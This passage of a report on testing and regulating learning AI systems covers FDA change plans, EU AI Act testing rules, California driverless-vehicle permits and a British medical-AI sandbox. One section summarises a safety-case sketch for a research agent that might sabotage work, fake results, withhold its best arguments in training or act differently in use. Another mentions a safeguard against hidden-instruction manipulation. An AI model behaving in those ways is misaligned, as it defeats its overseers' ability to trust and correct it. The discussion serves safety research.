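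The same method applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* considers a driverless car that has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The car then completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. With no winter record, the assessor can be 84.4% sure that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. With a record of 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios, this rises to 89.9%. Those winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

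The benefit of the winter record levels off within this range. By the 2021 formula, it would begin to shrink after about 2,200 winter scenarios. The 90% confidence level is also hard to justify, because the paper bases it on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, which doesn't imply any particular level of confidence. For example, summer could bring fewer wet roads but more children playing in the street. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so the 120-for-1,000 exchange doesn't show how much earlier evidence counts after retraining.

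### Approving the procedure for making changes

A regulator could also examine the retraining procedure once and then let the manufacturer use it repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for some medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that significant changes to a device generally need a new application. But under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further application.

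The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, its effect on performance and how often it will happen. It also states whether people or software will carry out the change, and whether every device will get the same one.
2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
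3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

The FDA's current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same three parts. Like the earlier edition, it is guidance and doesn't bind manufacturers, although the law behind it does.

The plan should contain only a limited number of specific, testable changes. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data of the same kind from the same patient population, add support for another make of scanner, or improve performance for a particular group of patients. It can't use the plan to change what the device is for. If a new version misses its pass marks, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law.

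The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, even continuously during use. It regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far the automatic updates can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

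*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

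Keeping the original targets prevents a gradual decline. If each version could have an error rate up to 10% higher than the one before it, the error rate could grow to 2.6 times its original value in ten updates without any version failing its test. The FDA guards against a similar decline between products. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan.

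Few AI-enabled devices have these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). A list of changes was reported for 90% of those plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. Some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models.

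European law has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined in its first assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

Delivery robots probably don't count as medical devices, but the hospital could put such a plan in its contract with the supplier. The plan might permit monthly retraining on the hospital's own routes but not a higher top speed or a new kind of cargo. The hospital and the supplier wouldn't have to renegotiate every update, but they would need just as many test trips. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease, so a medical manufacturer can realistically repeat that test for every version. Verifying a limit of one harmful error in 10,000 trips still takes 30,000 trips without a harmful error for each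 version, unless the plan also gives credit for earlier versions' trips.

A plan also has to limit the number of attempts. If the supplier can retrain and retest until a version passes, testing 14 versions whose error rates are all just over the allowed maximum gives about an even chance of at least one false approval. The modification protocol would therefore be a good place to specify how the hospital divides its 5% risk of false approval among the attempts.

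### Using continuous training to limit errors

If the robots learn continuously, the supplier changes each version before anyone can test it for long. The remaining option is to argue that training itself keeps the error rate low. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline such an argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs is for a very different system, an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results.

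The agent may be better at research than the people checking its work, so they need help to notice its mistakes. In training by debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who is right. The systems receive rewards accordingly. The aim is a game in which giving honest answers is the best strategy. The argument for safety then has four steps:

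1. Training has taught the system to play this game almost as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. In this setting, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is too low to cause unacceptable harm.

The third step deals with retraining. While the agent works, every answer and action goes through a debate, and the developers retrain the agent on the results after every $k$ decisions. If new kinds of task cause more errors, those errors reduce the agent's reward, and training should bring the error rate back down.

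The developers can correct an error only after the agent has made it. If $\rho$ is the most harm that one decision can do, the harm before the next round of training is at most $\rho k$. Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if this amount is small compared with everything at stake. Over $T$ decisions, they suggest that the total harm, compared with a system that always acts well, would be at most of the order of

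$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the share of errors left after the initial training. The first term covers the time needed to learn from errors. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the harm per decision from this source shrinks over time. The second term covers errors that training doesn't remove, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

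Suppose the hospital retrains its robots every night, after 200 trips. If a new lift confuses them, at most 200 deliveries arrive late before the next training. That is a nuisance, and one night's training may well fix it. But if each of those trips could deliver an overdose, retraining that night would be too late to protect the patients.

The fourth step depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the research agent takes 10,000 actions per run and that on average at most one in 1,000 is bad, or ten per run. If sabotage requires 100 bad actions, and they occur independently, the chance of sabotage is practically zero. But if the agent could save up its bad actions for one run, the chance could be as high as 10%. Buhl and colleagues therefore plan to erase the agent's computing environment after each run, so that it can't coordinate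 its actions across runs. They also assume that every remaining bad action is as harmful as possible. If a single one is enough for sabotage, an average of ten per run makes sabotage almost certain.

For this reason, as Buhl and colleagues state, the argument fails where a few errors can do great harm. In such cases, the fourth step is false by definition, and the third fails because developers can't wait for a disastrous error and then train it away. They would need a guarantee that the system won't behave well in training but differently in use. One suggestion is to hold the debate before the system acts and have it choose among several proposed actions, but Buhl and colleagues are far from confident that this would be enough.

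They write that, even for low stakes, the argument "is not strong with current techniques". A system might avoid using its best arguments in training so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. Human judges may also make the same mistake repeatedly, and training would then reinforce it. Continued training doesn't always reduce errors either, as Saunders and colleagues found with their Pong program.

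The hospital would also have to check that training was keeping the error rate down. If one trip in 100 is late, there are about two late deliveries a day, and staff would notice within a few weeks if that rate doubled. Harmful errors at the permitted rate happen once every 50 days. By the time the hospital had counted enough of them to detect a change, nightly retraining would have replaced the robots' software hundreds of times. Training also can't correct errors that nobody reports.

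### Matching the approach to the harm

Errors in aviation can be far more serious than late deliveries. European and US guidance on machine learning has left learning in flight out of scope, as did the study by Delseny and colleagues. The limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so developers can't let an aircraft learn by making catastrophic errors. Testing each version from scratch is also impractical, because the rule of three would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Developers can still collect data in flight, retrain the system on the ground and freeze the result before seeking approval, but the case for the new version has to rely heavily on evidence about its design.

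The hospital can use different approaches for different parts of the robot's work. Continuous learning is reasonable for choosing routes, where the worst result is usually a late delivery. A change plan with fixed pass marks is better for errors that matter more but are common enough to count, such as taking routine samples to the wrong desk. Collisions that injure people are rarer and more serious, so each version needs its own new clean trips. The hospital could require fewer trips by counting part of the old record, but only if the supplier can justify its confidence in the update. An error in the software that matches medicines to patients could cause an overdose, so the hospital should keep that software frozen and test it from the beginning after any change.

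This division works only if the learning part can't invalidate the earlier tests of the frozen parts. Suppose the emergency brake stays unchanged, but the route software learns to save time by going through the crowded entrance hall. The robots then encounter people at close range far more often, and the brake's clean record from quiet corridors no longer shows how often it will fail. The hospital would have to restrict where the route software can send the robots, or test the brake again whenever the routes change substantially.

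## What laws require before and during real-world tests

A law that demanded a proven error rate before any real-world test would make it impossible to collect the proof. Europe and California therefore allow such tests under other conditions, such as a submitted plan, supervision, or a time limit.

### Testing under Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider has to show that the system meets requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A real-world test that meets the Act's conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market, according to the definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*. Providers can therefore use the test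 to find out whether the system meets the requirements.

Article 60 covers tests outside a *regulatory sandbox*, which is a programme where a public authority supervises the development of new systems. Its main conditions are:

1. The provider submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, with the test's aims, methods, place, duration and monitoring.
2. The authority approves the test and the plan. If it hasn't answered within 30 days, its silence counts as approval, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise tacit approval.
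3. The provider registers the test in an EU database, with limited exceptions.
4. The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authority and explaining why.
5. People with suitable qualifications, training and authority oversee the test.
6. The people taking part have given informed consent.
7. It is possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

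The provider must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. It is also liable for any damage. But Article 60 sets no maximum error rate, and under the 30-day rule a test can start before anyone at the authority has read the plan.

If Article 60 applied to the hospital's robots, its time limit would suit the hospital's target fairly well. Six months at 200 trips a day gives about 36,500 trips, and the rule of three requires 30,000 without a harmful error. If one harmful error happened, the test would need 47,000 trips, which the extension would allow. A target ten times stricter would take more than four years at this rate, so the supplier would need a bigger fleet.

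### How consent works, and how it can distort a test

Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, sets out what consent involves. Before people take part, the provider must tell them the purpose of the test, how long they will be involved, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The provider must date and document their consent and give them a copy.

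The exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. For example, a smuggler who has agreed to a test of smuggling-detection software will probably behave differently. Article 60 then allows a test without consent only if neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. This makes the test similar to a silent trial, because police would break the condition if they used an output against somebody.

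Requiring consent can also make the measured error rate misleading. Suppose that CV-screening software wrongly rejects one in 50 applicants with gaps in their careers and one in 1,000 others. If 20% of applicants have gaps, the overall error rate is one in 208. Now suppose that half of those with gaps refuse to take part, perhaps because they distrust the software, and everyone else agrees. The error rate in the test is then one in 321. The provider can correct for this if it knows how many people in each group refused, but it may have little information about people who withheld their data.

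### Which decisions a tester can reverse

CV screening also shows how a provider can meet the reversibility condition. An employer might have the software sort 2,000 applications, have recruiters read every one as well, and send no rejections until the recruiters have finished. If the software rejects a good candidate, a recruiter can put her back on the list. The employer has to do this before filling the job, while reversing the decision can still help her. If the recruiters found no wrong rejections in the 2,000 applications, the upper bound on the error rate would be one in 667, assuming the recruiters' own judgements are right.

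A moving vehicle can't meet the condition in any useful sense, because the decisions that matter most for safety can't be undone. A supervisor can disregard a planned turn if she has time, and a car that has slowed down needlessly can speed up again. But nobody can reverse a collision, and in the Tempe crash the software sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The hospital's robots make both reversible and irreversible decisions. A nurse can send back a medicine that arrives on the wrong ward if she notices before a patient takes it, but she can't undo a collision with a visitor. The supplier could therefore meet the condition for the software that chooses destinations, but not for the software that steers.

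### What Europe changed in 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to allow real-world tests of more kinds of AI system. Article 60 of the Act had applied only to the uses listed in one of its annexes, such as recruitment. It now also covers high-risk AI in products regulated under certain EU safety laws, including the rules on medical devices.

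A new Article 60a covers products with their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. Each member state may decide whether to allow tests of these products. If it does, it must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission before using it. The provider and the responsible authority must agree on a plan for each test, so it seems that an authority's failure to respond would not count as approval.

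The framework must also include points (d) to (j) of Article 60's list of conditions, which cover the time limit, qualified oversight and consent, among other things. Article 60a doesn't require reversibility, which is point (k). This omission makes tests of cars possible, but the only replacement is a general duty to ensure "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. A member state could make this duty more specific, for example by setting a speed limit for early tests.

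The amendment left Article 61 unchanged, so providers must still tell participants how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. In a car, there may be nothing useful to tell them, and national frameworks will have to work out what this duty means for a passenger. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

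The amendment also gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one regulatory sandbox running, a year later than the original deadline. Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026 then set detailed rules, and its reasoning appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority, and the plan can include real-world tests. Participation is normally free for small companies.

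Completing a sandbox programme doesn't amount to approval or create a presumption that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. The company gets written proof of what it did and an exit report, which assessors should take into account to speed up their work. For cars and aircraft, sandboxes can include real-world tests only to the extent that the separate laws on those products have adopted the Act's requirements.

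### California's permits and mileage conditions

California regulates driverless cars through a sequence of permits. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. In April 2026, new rules extended this approach and allowed heavy driverless trucks in the state, as described in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

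| Vehicle | Test miles with a driver | Test miles without a driver | Total before commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (cars) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy (trucks) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

At least 200,000 of a truck's miles have to be in California, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

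These distances are far too short to show that a vehicle is safe. Even if a car drives its 50,000 miles alone without crashing, its crash rate could be 18 times the human rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A car that crashes ten times as often as people do would have a 19% chance of driving that far without a crash. Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths, 275 million miles, is 2,750 times the total that California requires of a car. The miles with a safety driver reflect the driver's skill as well as the car's.

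The mileage works better as a minimum amount of experience, and most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case that companies must now submit. The safety case must cover at least 14 areas chosen by the DMV, with evidence for each. DMV staff evaluate it and can bring in outside experts. This is much more demanding than federal practice in the previous decade, when companies could volunteer a safety assessment and regulators didn't comment on it.

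Before granting a deployment permit, the California DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the tests show no "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries. The rules don't define that phrase. A numerical definition would be easier to check, but no company could prove a low death rate from 100,000 miles, so the DMV would still have to judge the other evidence. Companies can't deploy until the DMV approves their application, even if it doesn't respond. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's utilities regulator.

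A company that changes its service after getting a permit may have to provide more evidence. Covington lists seven kinds of change that need a modified permit, from a different level of automation to different days of operation, and each brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. These requirements make sense when a change puts the cars in new conditions, but having to drive more test miles before correcting a service also gives a company a reason to delay the correction.

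The new rules make it easier to monitor cars once they are in use. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, stuck vehicles and miles travelled, so the DMV can now calculate rates for companies that publish only crashes. It can also restrict a company's fleet size, areas, speed or weather conditions without withdrawing its permit, whereas in the Cruise case it suspended the driverless permits altogether. A regulator with milder options may act sooner, when the evidence of danger is still weak.

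### The AI Airlock in British healthcare

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a regulatory sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to spring 2026. The agency chose seven products from 51 applications and described the results in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | What its case study found |
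|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes of medical consultations | A safeguard that worked in offline tests made no significant difference in use |
| Nu and Aegis | Advise and monitor people who are losing weight | Features that are each low-risk can together act as a medical device |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital stays for discharge | The measures used to monitor the product can also decide whether an update goes ahead |
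| Eye2Gene | Helps identify genetic eye diseases | With few patients and uncertain diagnoses, it is hard to define a warning sign |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Good average results can hide poor results for some groups of patients |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | An update improved performance, but current guidance didn't make clear whether it needed a new assessment |
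| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | The software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and many of the extra ones seem to be real |

Only TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler went beyond simulation exercises. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the companies also did the testing and analysis themselves, so the findings are useful examples but not independent checks.

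The TORTUS study gives the clearest comparison of evidence before and after a product goes into use. The company tested two safeguards offline and then in a silent run on real consultations. One, which removes invented content from the notes, worked in both settings. The other stops users from manipulating the software with hidden instructions. In offline tests, where testers tried to do this, it greatly reduced content outside the product's purpose. It had no significant effect in the real consultations because the doctors weren't trying to manipulate the software.

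The offline result was correct, but it concerned a situation that hardly arose in practice. The software went beyond its purpose even without manipulation. About 39% of real notes showed some sign of this, such as a suggested diagnosis, when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when safeguards were active. Other safeguards presumably account for most of that improvement.

The study also raised doubts about human checking. The software's precision, the share of its output that was correct, was 0.989 in real use, or about one error in 91. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected doctors to check such reliable notes less carefully as they got used to them. More errors would then stay in the notes, just as more of the robots' errors do harm when their supervisor's attention drifts. The MHRA therefore recommends monitoring how human oversight changes over a product's life, perhaps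 by tracking how long doctors spend on each note or how much they edit. It also recommends comparing the software with doctors, some of whom said they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes.

Octopath had a different problem with the standard of comparison. If software finds dividing cells that pathologists miss, counting every disagreement as an error makes it look worse than it is. Molecular staining supported many of the extra detections, so the pathologists' count may have been less accurate than Octopath's. Octopath's sensitivity of about 91% also varied noticeably from week to week, which a single test before approval would not have shown.

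The agency concludes that companies should still produce strong evidence before approval, but should design it around real use and decide then what to monitor afterwards. For example, if a company's tests assume that doctors read every note, it should plan from the start to check whether they do. Joining the Airlock doesn't get a product approved, and the MHRA notes that the report isn't formal guidance. The report would be more useful to companies if it also stated how much evidence is enough before approval, since "lifecycle" monitoring could otherwise become a reason to accept weak tests.

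### Weapons that nobody can test in a real war

The circular problem is hardest for armies. A developer of driverless cars can collect data on ordinary roads, but in peacetime nobody can observe how an autonomous weapon performs against a real enemy. Exercises help, although the opposing side follows safety rules and isn't trying to kill anyone.

An enemy also chooses the situations the weapon encounters. Suppose a weapon misidentifies one target in 1,000 on average in tests, but one in five vehicles painted with a certain pattern. An enemy who discovers this will paint the pattern on as many vehicles as possible. The test average then doesn't predict the error rate in war, however many trials it included.

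US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (reissued January 2023), requires thorough checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. These should show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Developers must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive sets no numerical limit on such failures.

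Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive mainly concerns weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

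Changes after the initial operational tests require new checks. Developers have to repeat earlier tests to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work (regression testing), and automate these tests where feasible. They also have to identify and test any new operating states. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

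This rule is stricter than one that covers only software changes, since the enemy can change the operating conditions overnight. But a regression test can only repeat situations that somebody has already thought of. If an army retrains a weapon during a war on data from the fighting, it has the most relevant data so far but the least time to test the result.

### Bystanders who never agreed to take part

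A passenger in a driverless car can consent to a test, but a pedestrian in its path usually can't. The AI Act defines a subject of a real-world test as somebody who "participates" in it, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If pedestrians count as participants, the provider needs their consent before they cross the road, which makes tests on public streets practically impossible. If they don't count, the consent rules protect passengers but not pedestrians.

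The hospital would have the same problem even if nearly everyone agreed. If 1,000 people visit each day and 99% consent, the other ten still walk through the same corridors. The robots would have to avoid those ten without being able to recognise them easily, so each refusal would in effect block the whole test.

Defenders of road tests can reply that people don't agree to share the road with learner drivers either. This is a good reply if the test is about as dangerous as ordinary traffic, but nobody knows beforehand how dangerous the software is. A careful supervisor can still keep the danger low, so the comparison is more convincing for a supervised test than for a car driving alone. Learner drivers also live among the people they endanger, whereas a company can choose whose streets to use and keeps the profits.

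In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Some risks become known only in use, so he asks when such an experiment is acceptable and derives 16 conditions from four principles of medical ethics.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; the experimenters monitor risks and respect privacy; they can and will adapt or stop the experiment; they contain the risks as far as reasonably possible; they scale up deliberately; they keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in; they don't undermine society's resilience |
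| Doing good | Social benefits are reasonable to expect; it is clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Subjects know about the experiment; democratically legitimate bodies approve it; subjects can influence it; subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay outside the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly; hazards and benefits are fairly distributed; harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation |

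The first condition gives an ethical reason to begin with logs, silent trials and simulation. A supplier that tests its robots among visitors to learn something a simulator could have shown exposes those people to needless danger.

Under van de Poel's approach, bystanders don't each need to sign a form, because approval by a legitimate public body and a say in how the experiment runs can partly replace individual consent. In the hospital, patients' representatives could approve the test and have the power to stop it, while the hospital posts signs to inform visitors and keeps one entrance free of robots. This approach seems the most workable for shared spaces, but a majority may approve a test whose risks fall on a few people, which is why the conditions on fair distribution and compensation matter.

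European and Californian law each provide some of these safeguards. Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires developers to inform participants, let them withdraw and protect those who are vulnerable, but it doesn't extend these protections to anyone else. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles provide for public approval, expansion in stages and the power to stop, but they give pedestrians no way to withdraw.

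### The argument that waiting costs lives

Delay can also harm people who never agreed to it. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND report, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It simulates American road deaths in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all futures in the short term and in every future in the long term. In many futures, the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

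Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and about 33,000 people die annually at the 2013 rate. If self-driving cars that are 10% safer took over a tenth of those miles, they would prevent about 330 deaths a year. If they improved until they were 90% safer, they would prevent about 2,900 a year, and more people would already have these cars by then if they were introduced early. Driving experience may also help the cars improve sooner.

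The result depends on the cars being safer than people from the first day and continuing to improve. It could reverse if early crashes scared the public enough that far fewer people used the better cars later. Cruise's withdrawal after one crash suggests that a company can lose its service quickly, although Waymo kept growing.

Nobody can verify before release that self-driving cars have a death rate 10% lower than human drivers'. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement would take about 51 billion miles by the method behind Kalra and Paddock's table, or more than 300 years at Waymo's average pace since January 2025. So a regulator has to decide whether to release cars that are probably safer but might be worse, rather than choose between cars known to be 10% safer and cars known to be 90% safer.

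Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a self-driving car is 10% safer than human drivers and a 30% chance that it is 50% more dangerous. Replacing human drivers with it would raise expected deaths by 8%. If the cars drove a tenth of all American miles and turned out to be more dangerous, they would cause about 1,600 extra deaths a year.

A small release is much less risky. Injuries are common enough that a regulator would have about an 80% chance of detecting cars 50% worse than human drivers within 37 million miles. Over that distance, these cars would cause about 14 extra injuries and 0.2 extra deaths, and the regulator could then stop them. The argument against waiting is therefore a good reason to start small releases before the evidence is complete, but a weak reason to start large ones. Even small releases require companies to report injuries and mileage promptly for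 each software version.
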